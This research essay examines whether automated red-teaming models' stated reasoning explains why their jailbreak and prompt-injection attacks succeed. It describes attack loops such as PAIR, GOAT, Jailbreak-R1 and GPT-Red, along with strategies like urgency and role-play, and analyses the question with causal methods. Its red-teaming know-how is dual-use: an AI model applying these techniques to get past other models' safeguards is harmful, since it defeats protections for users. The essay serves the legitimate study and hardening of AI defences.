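# Whether a red-teaming model's stated reasoning explains why its adversarial prompts work

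## Red-teaming models and the reasoning they write down

Automated red teaming tests a language model by having another model write prompts meant to make it break its rules. Developers train chatbots and software agents to refuse certain requests and to rank some instructions above others. Red teams look for wordings that get past this training so that developers can fix the weaknesses. People first did this work by hand, and many still do, but it is slow and expensive. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, propose automating known kinds of attack so that human testers can look for new ones.

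The red-teaming model, or attacker, writes prompts to test another model, the target. It usually tries to cause one of two failures. In a jailbreak, the target gives the user something it should have refused to provide. In an indirect prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong, but a third party has planted an instruction in a web page, email or document that the target reads while working for the user. Many attackers write down what they are trying, and why, before they write the prompt. Some researchers present that text as a way to see how the attack works.

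### One round of an attack

Suppose a café runs a chatbot that has been told to keep next week's special secret. A person or a benchmark gives the attacker the goal of getting the name of the dish. The attacker writes a prompt and a short text about what it will try, called the rationale or stated reasoning. The strategy is the approach that the rationale names, such as an appeal to urgency. A program extracts the prompt and sends only that to the target. A judge (a classifier or another language model) then decides whether the target's answer counts as a success. If it does not, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's score, and uses them in the next round.

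In round one, the attacker asks directly and the chatbot declines. In round two, the attacker writes that the direct question failed and that a helpful assistant may find it harder to turn away a customer in a hurry. It then poses as a customer who has five minutes to settle a birthday dinner. The chatbot names the dish, and the judge records a success.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced an early and influential version of this loop, called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Their attacker keeps the full history of its attempts, while the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones. They ran 30 conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so a single goal used at most 90 prompts.

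*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more elaborate loop, in which an attacker model at OpenAI has a computer terminal and a tool for querying the target. The attacker saves a draft attack to a file, submits the file, and gets back a record of everything the target did, along with feedback from judge models. Often it also sees the probabilities that the target gave to each piece of text. It can then edit the draft and try again, or write code that produces variants.

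Whether an adversarial prompt counts as a success depends on the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators most often, in 88% of cases, but it flagged 16% of the pairs they had cleared. The team chose Llama Guard, an open-source safety classifier, which wrongly flagged only 7% of those pairs but missed 47% of the jailbreaks the annotators had found.

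The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, that the judge counts as successful. Studies define success differently. For PAIR, the rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which any of the prompts worked, which was 48% against GPT-4 and 0% against Claude 2. Pavlova and colleagues hold several conversations per request and count the request as a success if any conversation contains an unsafe reply. With ten conversations per request, they reached 97% against Llama 3.1.

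Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, count an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it gets the top score on a harm scale from 0 to 5. Their headline success rate of 97.14% pools four attackers and nine targets. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got such an answer from at least one target. The rates for individual attackers ranged from 90% down to about 13%. They decline to compare their rate with those of other studies because methods of deciding what counts as a jailbreak differ so much.

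These definitions matter when interpreting rationales. If one success in 90 tries is enough, there may be up to 89 other prompts for the same goal, each with a rationale that confidently predicted what the prompt would do.

### What attackers write besides the prompt

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Chao and colleagues built this into PAIR for interpretability and because models often do better on difficult tasks when they reason this way. With each new prompt, their attacker fills in a field called "improvement", where it assesses the new attempt against the earlier ones.

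*Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) includes an example log from a descendant of PAIR. In it, the attacking model writes that its last prompt did not work, that it must get around ethical concerns, and that it will switch to storytelling. The target refused the resulting prompt too.

PAIR's attacker has a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, which steers it toward one of three approaches: logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, or role-play. The prompt also contains sample assessments and explanations of why such attacks may succeed. Some of what reads as the attacker's own diagnosis therefore follows a human-written pattern.

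Pavlova and colleagues asked for more. Their system, GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), has the attacker return four fields on every turn, in this order:

- an observation on how the target responded to the last message
- a thought about progress toward the goal
- a strategy for the next message
- the reply, which is the only part that goes to the target

The four fields are ordered so that the attacker breaks a complicated attack into steps and reflects on the target's last answer before writing again. It draws its strategies from seven known techniques, which its instructions define and which it may combine freely. All four fields stay in the attacker's own record of the conversation, so by the third turn it is reading its earlier observations and strategies as well as the target's answers.

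Such formats are still in use. The attacker in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) fills in a "justification" and a "prompt" for each round. Other designs divide the work among several models, so the model that explains a failure may differ from the one that writes the next attempt. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports good results from having the target diagnose why an attack failed while a separate attacker writes the new one.

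Developers train reasoning models to think at length before they answer. The models output this thinking as separate text, so researchers no longer have to ask for it in a special field. Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models a single system prompt and ten turns of conversation with each target. The attackers planned in scratchpads that the targets could not see. One attacker, Qwen3 235B, did badly, largely because it kept writing its tactics in the conversation, where the target could read them.

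Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attacks, often write their reasoning before the attack. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes Jailbreak-R1, which writes a reasoning trace and then the attack, and only the attack reaches the target. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker writes a reason in a marked section before the text it plants. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) score the reasoning itself during training. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time.

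Red teams cannot always read the attacking model's private reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) points out that users of deployed reasoning models see only the final text. A red team that uses another company's model as its attacker may therefore have to rely on any explanation the model includes in its visible answer.

An attacker model can also find prompts that work without stating any reasoning. The one in *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) gets a policy or an example of bad behaviour, but no human-written strategies. It produces between 1,000 and 10,000 candidate prompts in one step, and the system keeps those that work best.

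### The claim that the attack is interpretable

Researchers first called prompts like PAIR's "interpretable" because they are ordinary prose that anyone can read, unlike most of the output of GCG, the leading automated attack in 2023. GCG used mathematical optimisation to find strings of characters that jailbroke a target model when added to a request. The strings mostly looked like gibberish, and finding one took hundreds of thousands of queries.

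Chao and colleagues list interpretability among their contributions because people can understand the prompts and because PAIR includes "interpretable, chain-of-thought improvement assessments". Robey (2024), one of PAIR's lead authors, repeats their sentence word for word in the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The sentence doesn't make clear whether readers are supposed to learn the attacker's plan from the assessments or the reason the target complied.

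Later papers use similar words for different things. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues write that their readable prompts make "adversarial strategies transparent for analysts". A footnote defines "human-interpretable" as seeming naturally coherent to a human reader, so the claim is about the prompts, even though the attack is built from a complex network of written reasoning. They do go beyond readability by suggesting that analysts who can read a prompt can also know the strategy behind it.

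In *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025), people give the attacker a list of principles, and the attacker chooses which to combine. One principle, "Expand", adds three sentences to the front of a prompt. Under the heading "Transparency in Jailbreak Strategy", Xiong and colleagues say the system is uniquely able to identify the most effective strategy for a given request and target. As evidence, they report that "Expand" was the main strategy in 12% of the successful queries, and that "Expand" together with the insertion of a set phrase accounted for 9.8%. These are shares of the successes, so a principle that the attacker picks often will rank high even if it works no better than the others.

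Xiong and colleagues also name PAIR among earlier methods that suffer from a "lack of interpretability". Two years earlier, Chao and colleagues, who developed PAIR, had listed interpretability as one of its strengths. Chao and colleagues consider an attack interpretable if people can read the prompt and the reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues seem to want a known set of moves that a person can inspect, swap and count.

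Among 2026 papers, *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) comes closest to making a claim about causes. Its system attacks models that take images as well as text. One language model invents named strategies and arranges them in a tree, a second turns each strategy into test cases, and a third sorts the failures by cause. Before a test case counts, a checker gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it carries out the strategy as described, a property called strategy adherence.

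Li and colleagues write that the check is meant to ensure that the recorded success rate "reflects genuine strategy effectiveness" and not the effect of test cases that departed from the plan. The system then refines the strategies that score well and looks for new ones when none does. It thus credits each successful test case to the strategy it is labeled with.

The claim to be tested is that the rationale for a successful attack explains why the attack worked. Chao and colleagues do not put it so strongly, but if the claim were true, the rationale would be useful to someone repairing the target.

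### What developers do with the finds

Developers feed the results of red teaming back into training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and had used GPT-Red's predecessors on every production model since GPT-5.2. In one test that the company kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

Training a model on many successful attacks does not guarantee that it will resist new ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hardened the same small model against attacks found by two different attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith had succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33.39%, yet the model hardened on PISmith's attacks was weaker. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks broke it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the model hardened on RL-Hammer's attacks. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition.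 An attacker that finds a working strategy keeps rewording it, and training on thousands of rewordings may fix one weakness and leave the rest open.

Their experiment is about the variety of attacks and doesn't involve rationales. If the only repair is retraining on the prompts, a mistaken rationale may do little harm. It causes trouble when a person has to identify the weakness in order to write a filter, request more examples of the same kind or report the problem as fixed, because the rationale is then the most convenient description available.

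Suppose the developer of the café's chatbot reads in the attacker's reasoning that it appealed to urgency, concludes that the chatbot gives in to hurried customers, and trains it on a few thousand hurried messages. If urgency was the cause, this fixes the problem. But the attack may have worked because it mentioned a birthday, or because the chatbot reveals the secret dish to one in five polite customers whatever they write. In either case, a patient customer can still learn the secret, and the developer has stopped looking for other causes.

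## Why the attacker wrote a prompt and why the target gave way

The developer of the café's chatbot took the attacker's stated plan as an explanation of the chatbot's weakness. The rationale is a model's report on itself when it explains why the attacker posed as a hurried customer, since that depends on what happened inside the attacker. It is a hypothesis about why the chatbot then named the dish, because the answer depends on what happened inside the chatbot, a different model whose internals the attacker usually cannot see.

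People who write to persuade are in the same position. A fundraiser may truthfully report that she wrote a letter to make donors feel guilty, even though a donor gave because it came on payday. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) represents this difference in a statistical model of text, with separate variables for the property the writer intended and the property the reader perceives. The two have the same effect on the outcome if readers perceive the writer's intent correctly and certain other assumptions hold.

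An attacker's rationale can correctly explain why it wrote a prompt but not why the target gave way, or the reverse. For example, the attacker may have posed as a hurried customer because it reasoned that urgency would persuade the chatbot, while the chatbot responded to the mention of a birthday. Or an attacker trained on thousands of hurried messages might have written another one regardless of its rationale, and the urgency might still be what worked.

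### What the attacker can report and what it has to guess

Researchers disagree about how well language models can report on themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. A second model predicted the first model's answer to one question from its answer to the other, and it did better when it could also read the first model's explanation. Depending on the model family, a model's own explanations removed 30 to 36% of the prediction errors, while explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer removed 28 to 33%. The models did seem to have some knowledge of themselves that the unrelated models lacked, but it gave their explanations an advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

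In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the internals of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. That model and its close variants generally learned to do this better than the others, including one almost nine times its size. But even they needed training to do it, which an attacker that simply writes a rationale has not had.

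Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the models may have relied on the input rather than on access to their own activity. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They did no better on their own text than on other models' text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that this kind of self-access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

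Any advantage an attacker has in describing itself does not extend to the target, which it can only describe as an outsider. In an experiment by Mayne and colleagues, outsiders' explanations of models were nearly as helpful as the models' own, so an outsider's guess can be a good one. But the questions in that experiment listed only a handful of features, and an adversarial prompt has far more that could matter.

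*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* measures how much an outsider misses when diagnosing a failed attack. The same underlying model diagnosed failed attacks either from inside the target's session or from a separate session that received an account of what had happened. A separate attacker then wrote the next attempt. Attacks succeeded in 63.2% of tasks with the inside diagnosis and 57.3% with the outside one. The inside diagnosis got worse when the researchers deleted the target's reasoning from the session. With Opus 4.7 as the target, for example, the success rate of direct misuse attacks fell from 42% to 25%.

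Those diagnoses are about failed prompts. The attacker writes its rationale for a successful prompt before the target answers, so that rationale is a prediction. In loops like PAIR's, the search ends when the judge records a success, so the attacker never revisits why the prompt worked.

Some attackers get more feedback than others, but Wallace and colleagues assume that even GPT-Red can't look inside its target and can send it only a limited number of queries. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a separate feedback model receives several prompts, ranked by a score for how close the target came to complying, and writes an explanation of why each did better than the next. Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that the attacker's own reasoning contains no information about that score. In their example, the better of two prompts uses role-play,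 and the feedback model credits the role-play. But two separately written prompts differ in many ways, and the ranking is consistent with any explanation that cites one of those differences.

### Four premises

Anyone who explains a successful attack by the strategy named in its rationale relies on four premises:

1. The rationale shapes the prompt.
2. The prompt carries out the named strategy.
3. The named strategy changes the target's response.
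4. The prompt's other features, or repeated sampling alone, would not have been enough.

If the rationale does not shape the prompt, the attacker would have written much the same prompt after different reasoning, or after none. The rationale would then be like one written afterwards to fit an existing output, even though it comes first on the page. Reading more rationales won't reveal this, since we would expect them to fit their prompts either way. Researchers have to change the rationale and see whether the prompt changes. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) sets out a general procedure for language-model agents, in which researchers replace one step of the written reasoning with its contradiction, let the agent continue, and measure how much the final answer changes. For an attacker, one could replace the reasoning about urgency with reasoning about flattery. If the new prompt still includes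 the hurried customer, the reasoning about urgency was not what produced that detail.

A prompt can also depart from its plan. The rationale then describes a prompt that nobody sent, and the attack's success is no evidence for the strategy. Strategy adherence is the easiest premise to check, because a person or a model can compare the plan with the prompt, as the checker in TreeTeaming does. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* provides some indirect evidence that attackers do depart from their plans. The researchers also had the target write the next attack on itself. In one of its two agent frameworks, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of these tasks, yet attack success fell by more than 20 points. The researchers consider this consistent with attacks that weakened or left out the strategy in the model's own diagnosis, but they did not observe this directly.

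An attacker can also follow its plan exactly even though the named strategy makes no difference to the target. The rationale then accurately describes how the attacker wrote the prompt but is a poor guide to fixing the target. Detecting this requires evidence from the target, which researchers can get by removing the strategy from the prompt and running it again, or by studying the target's internals. Xiong and colleagues counted the strategies in successful CoP prompts, but such counts are not enough to show that a strategy made the difference, because prompts that share a strategy tend to share other features too.

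Finally, the named strategy may help a little in an attack that would have worked anyway, because repetition alone can produce a success. If a target reveals its secret in one of every 20 attempts whatever the wording, 90 independent attempts, PAIR's limit for one goal, have a 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%, chance of extracting it at least once. Testing this requires a baseline with the same number of attempts and no strategy.

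Wallace and colleagues ran a related comparison with a prompted attacker. Its success rate rose with the number of queries even when each attempt was independent, but it rose further when the attacker could see the results of earlier attempts, so repetition explains only part of the increase. However, the experiment varied the attacker's access to feedback, not its rationale.

### The causal chain in symbols

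Sabbaghi and colleagues write a successful attack as a set of nested functions:

Judge(T(A(S)), I) = 1

The attacker A turns a reasoning string S into a prompt, the target T turns the prompt into a response, and the judge returns 1 if the response achieves the goal I. Their S includes instructions and earlier steps as well as the latest rationale. It helps to separate the rationale from the rest of what the attacker has read, here called the context:

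prompt = A(context, rationale)

response = T(prompt)

success = Judge(response, goal)

If the target receives only the prompt, the attacker's rationale can affect success only by changing the prompt. The attacker's context can influence the prompt directly or through the rationale. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for ordinary question answering. It measures the direct effect by changing the question while keeping the written reasoning the same, and the indirect effect by keeping the question and swapping in the reasoning from a changed question.

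Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the same method on questions with a planted hint, and find that reasoning can carry part of the hint's effect to the answer without ever mentioning the hint. An attacker's rationale could likewise be incomplete and still shape the prompt. For example, a friendly reply from the target in round one might change the tone of the next rationale, and through it the next prompt, even if the rationale never mentions the reply.

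For the effect of the rationale on the prompt, let f be 1 if the prompt has the feature that the rationale names and 0 if it does not. The operator do(...), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, means that an experimenter sets a variable instead of just observing it:

effect on the prompt = Pr(f = 1 | do(rationale)) − Pr(f = 1 | do(no rationale))

This formula tracks one feature. A rationale can change many others, so a full test would compare the prompts as wholes.

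For the effect on success, let w stand for everything in the prompt except the named feature, and let Y(f, w) be the average success rate. Write w₁ for the rest of the prompt as the attacker writes it with the rationale, and w₀ for the rest as it writes it without. The effect of the named feature, with the rest of the prompt fixed, is:

Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₁)

If every prompt written with the rationale has the feature, and no prompt written without it does, the whole effect of the rationale on success splits into two parts:

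Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₀) = [Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₁)] + [Y(0, w₁) − Y(0, w₀)]

The first bracket is the contribution of the named feature. The second is the contribution of everything else in the prompt that changed because the attacker wrote a rationale. The second can be large even if the rationale mentions none of those other changes.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example with the same structure. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Comparing patients on the drug with patients off it measures the combined effect of the drug and the aspirin. Likewise, comparing attacks with and without a rationale measures the combined effect of urgency and whatever came with it.

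### A code word and an appeal to urgency

In a hypothetical case, a target has instructions to keep a code word secret. An attacker writes a rationale that names urgency as its tactic, then writes 100 prompts that all press for a quick answer. It also writes 100 prompts without a rationale, none of which are urgent. An editor then removes the urgency from the first 100 prompts and changes nothing else.

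| Prompts | Urgent? | Rest of the prompt | Successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with the rationale | Yes | w₁ | 60 |
| The same prompts with urgency edited out | No | w₁ | 55 |
| Written without a rationale | No | w₀ | 40 |

The rationale raised the success rate by 20 points, but removing urgency, the feature it names, lowered the rate by only 5. The other 15 points came from something else, perhaps from the attacker writing longer or more courteous messages once it had reasoned about the task. The rationale shaped the prompts, the prompts carried out the strategy, and urgency had some effect. But the rationale doesn't adequately explain why the target gave way, because the prompts' other features were usually enough without urgency.

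Comparing an attacker with and without reasoning would show only the 20-point difference. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports such a comparison, in which reasoning helped a small attacker. In *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), reasoning helped only after the attacker had trained on examples. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from the strategies the attackers named.

The reading of the code-word figures depends on their being the true rates. If the 60 and the 55 came from two independent sets of 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 19 points. Comparing each prompt with its own edited version could narrow that range. The target, the judge and the number of attempts per prompt also have to be the same throughout.

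The 5-point estimate also assumes that the editor removed all of the urgency and nothing else. It is probably too low if some urgency remained, and may be too high if the edits left the messages clumsy. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of a single attribute as the effect of changing it while the distribution of the rest of the text stays the same. This requires that the attribute could be present or absent whatever the rest of the text contains. A message about a door that closes in two minutes doesn't meet this requirement, because the editor can't remove the urgency without removing the story.

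*Text-Transport* (2023) measures a "natural" effect instead, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion. The natural effect of urgency might include the effects of brevity and apology. That figure would help someone decide whether to flag urgent messages, but it would not show whether the urgency itself made the target give way.

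The split into 5 and 15 also assumes that none of the prompts written without a rationale were urgent. Suppose some were, and that editing the urgency out of them lowered their success rate from 40% to 38%. The rest of the prompt would then account for 17 of the 20 points, and the additional urgency for 3.

The hardest assumption to defend is that urgency adds the same amount whatever else the prompt contains. Suppose the editor added urgency to the prompts written without a rationale, and their success rate rose by 18 points, from 40% to 58%. Urgency adds only 5 points to the other set because the features already there have much of the same effect. Of the 20 points, urgency would then account for 18 if it were added first, leaving 2 for the other features, but only 5 if it were added last, leaving 15.

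The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also warns that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect under one definition of the indirect effect, but not under another, equally natural one. Conversely, a test can miss an effect that depends on another factor. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only alongside aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug appears useless. An editor who tried urgency only in bare prompts could miss its effect in the same way.

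### Plausible, useful and true explanations

Urgency is a plausible explanation, meaning one that readers find convincing, even before anyone runs an experiment, because people do give way to customers in a hurry. Finding urgency in both the rationale and the successful prompt makes the explanation more convincing, but such a match can be weak evidence about causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, found this inside models that answered questions with and without written reasoning. When the two runs used similar internal features, those features were only slightly more likely to have a large effect on the answer.

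A useful explanation helps someone do something, such as predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues measure this as the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an observer knows that most of the original code-word prompts worked and predicts that every edited one will too. That observer is right 55% of the time. A second observer, who has read the rationale and believes that urgency was the cause, predicts that every edited prompt will fail and is right 45% of the time. The score is (0.45 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about −22%, so the rationale made the predictions worse.

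The same rationale was useful to the attacker, whose success rate rose by 20 points. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* uses this second kind of standard, judging a diagnosis by whether the next attack succeeds. A mistaken diagnosis can meet that standard if it leads the attacker to a rewrite that happens to help.

A true explanation names something that made the difference. On the simple reading of the code-word figures, urgency made the target somewhat more likely to reveal the word, but it was not the main reason the prompts worked. If the developer believed it was the main reason and completely removed urgency's effect on the target, the success rate of these prompts would fall from 60% to 55%.

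## How training shapes the reasoning an attacker writes

Some attacker models learn to write rationales from examples and are then trained with rewards against target models. Published training procedures describe where those examples came from and what the developers rewarded afterwards, so they help show whether anything in training pushed the rationales toward accuracy.

### Where Jailbreak-R1's first rationales came from

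Jailbreak-R1 is a small attacker from June 2025 that writes a rationale and then a single prompt. In training, it first imitated about 2,000 examples, then practised writing varied prompts that kept to the goal, and finally practised against targets.

*Jailbreak-R1* describes in an appendix how the developers made the examples. They took existing attack prompts from a collection called WildTeaming, dropped the longest ones and those that a classifier judged to have strayed from their goal, and kept the 2,000 most varied. They then showed these prompts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, and asked for "a specific thought process to generate that attack prompt". Qwen wrote the thoughts and then its own attack prompt, and it could refer to the original when writing that prompt.

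The thoughts are therefore largely post hoc rationales for prompts that already existed. Qwen had not written the original prompts, so it could not report the reasons for their wording. It also saw no target's response, and none of the filters checked whether a prompt had ever worked. Given the hurried customer's message to the café, a model in this position would probably write that it planned to appeal to urgency. That explanation fits the message whether or not the writer had such a plan or the urgency affected any chatbot. However, Qwen wrote its own version of the prompt after the thoughts, and may have followed them.

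The trained attacker's rationales still show signs of this procedure. Its printed instructions contain a goal but no example prompt. Yet three of the four printed rationales from the full attacker's runs against Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 refer to an example, one of them as "the provided example". The attacker is probably repeating phrases from its training data, which Qwen prepared when it did have an example. If so, those phrases don't accurately describe what the attacker is doing.

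Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this mismatch in ordinary question answering. One model writes reasoning while seeing the answer, and a second model learns from that reasoning but must later work without the answer. To measure how much the answer steered the reasoning, they compared the first model's uncertainty about each next word with the answer visible and with it hidden. Telling the first model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the reasoning's overlap in wording with the answer but raised this measure of dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale, so reasoning can repeat less of an answer while depending on it more.

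Training on reasoning written with the answer in view can greatly reduce a model's performance. Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3. Some of the fall came from training data with little competition mathematics, since the score also dropped, to 44.2, with the team's best method for making the reasoning less dependent on the answer. On an open-ended benchmark the difference was small, with a score of 44.0 after training on such reasoning and 45.2 after training on ordinary forward reasoning. Writing an adversarial prompt is closer to the open-ended case, because many different prompts can work. An attacker trained on post hoc rationales could therefore still succeed often, and the problem would not be visible in its success rate.

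### What Jailbreak-R1's developers rewarded

After the imitation stage, the developers used three rewards.

| Reward | What earns it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A classifier decides that the prompt matches the goal | Second stage |
| Diversity | The prompt differs in wording and meaning from others written for the same goal | Second and third stages |
| Success | The judge counts the target's response as a jailbreak | Third stage |

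In the third stage, a failed prompt gets no reward, however original it is. None of the rewards depends on whether the rationale matches the prompt or identifies why a prompt succeeded, so a prompt that departs from its plan can get as much reward as one that follows it. In one published example of a successful prompt, the rationale describes a plan to imitate an institution's terminology and tone, but the prompt asks for the voice of a friend who talks in slang.

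Other developers have rewarded attackers for more than success, but usually not for accurate reasoning. SIRAJ's developers reward the format of the reasoning. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the diversity reward compares attacks by strategy. This encourages the attacker to try new approaches but doesn't establish that a strategy caused a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues are an exception because they score the reasoning itself.

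Jailbreak-R1's attacks on an intact target succeeded so rarely that the attacker had little to learn from. Its developers therefore weakened three copies of the target by training them on harmful answers. They then trained the attacker against these copies in order, weakest first, so anything it learned about why targets comply came from models with damaged defences.

In use, the attacker gets even less information. It writes its prompt in one round, without seeing any response, and its instructions do not name the target. Its success rate still ranged from 36% against Claude 3.5 to 89.5% against Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The attacker would write the same kinds of rationale for both. These rationales can reflect a general expectation about language models, but they can't explain why a prompt worked on Vicuna and failed on Claude.

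### The comparison of thinking with no thinking

The developers compared attackers that wrote out their thinking with attackers that did not, as the number of attempts grew. Thinking helped only after they fine-tuned the model on the examples, not when they only prompted it to think. They suggest that the thoughts help the attacker plan and carry out its strategies.

That may be right, which would mean the fine-tuned attacker had learned to use its thoughts as plans. But the thoughts could also help by adding variety. If each attempt opens with different thoughts, the prompts that follow will probably differ more, which helps when only one attempt has to succeed. The thoughts would then affect the prompts without correctly describing how the prompts worked.

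The developers also trained a version called Jailbreak-R1-Zero without the examples, though it still wrote out its thinking and went through the later training stages. Its average success rate was 55.9%, compared with 65.2% for the full version, and its prompts were less varied. But the examples contained attack prompts as well as post hoc rationales, so the gap in success rate doesn't show what the rationales contributed. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one attacker on the original examples and another on the same prompts with the rationales shuffled among them.

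### What a reward for success does to reasoning

In the kind of reinforcement learning used here, the attacker makes several attempts at the same goal. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average and makes the text of above-average attempts more likely. That text normally includes the reasoning, so training reinforces a false sentence in a successful attempt as much as a true one.

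Because the target sees only the prompt, two rationales that lead to the same prompt get the same reward, even if only one is right about the target. The worse explanation can even get a higher reward. Suppose the café's chatbot names the dish to 55% of patient customers who mention a birthday, to 60% of hurried customers who mention one, and to almost nobody else. One attacker reasons that hurried customers are hard to turn away, and sends hurried messages about birthdays. Another correctly reasons that the chatbot is responding mainly to the birthday, and sends patient messages about birthdays. The first attacker gets more reward, so training strengthens its reasoning, although it has missed the main cause.

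Rewarding only the outcome can also leave a model's reasoning with no effect on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks and rewarded them only for the answer. They then cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and scored how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means the answer was effectively fixed before the model began to reason.

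For Qwen2.5-3B, this score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Training without any reasoning worked about as well on tasks where the reasoning had little influence and was too vague for another model to recover the answer from it. On one puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

The influence of the reasoning rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a set of hard mathematics problems, that influence rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Rewarding success thus seems to keep the model using its reasoning when it needs to. It is less clear whether an attacker needs to reason, since the attacker in *Jailbreak-Zero* finds working prompts without stating any reasoning.

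In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collapse in DialTree, an attacker they trained to write its reasoning before each message in a conversation of up to five turns. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs that lacked either the reasoning or the message grew from almost none to over 70%. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if any of the target's responses passed a threshold for harmfulness, and 0 otherwise. Most early conversations failed, and the team suspects that penalising them also taught the attacker to avoid the markers that introduce the reasoning and the message.

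To fix this, they exempted those markers from the penalty, and they also discarded malformed outputs. These changes keep a place for the reasoning, but what the attacker writes there is still rewarded only through the success of the conversation. They leave rewards for intermediate reasoning to future work.

Training also defines success by what a particular judge accepts. When Guo and colleagues retested Jailbreak-R1, they counted only the most harmful responses and allowed one attempt. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 27%, compared with the 62% its developers reported. An attacker may therefore learn reasoning that produces whatever its training judge accepts.

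### GPT-Red

OpenAI instead built GPT-Red, released in July 2026, from GPT-5.5, which already wrote out its reasoning before the attack training began. Wallace and colleagues describe no stage in which the model imitated attacks that came with explanations. Nothing suggests that GPT-Red's rationales began as after-the-fact explanations of other people's prompts.

This attacker, though, was also rewarded for outcomes. The reward was zero if the final attack broke the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, it depended on whether the attack achieved its goal or, for jailbreaks, on how harmful the response was. The target models trained at the same time and were rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI also mixed in some of its usual training, partly to keep the attacker honest, but does not report measuring whether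 this made the attacker's reasoning about its attacks more accurate.

In one published log of a harmless task, the target had to report the first European car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report the second. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five wordings of the same trick, five times each. Four wordings worked every time and the fifth worked once. This is evidence that wording mattered to that target, and it is much better evidence than Jailbreak-R1 has. But the fifth wording differed from the others in more than one way, and GPT-Red does not consider in its printed reasoning which difference was responsible. It notes that its original version passes and submits it. An attacker trained for reward has no reason to investigate further.

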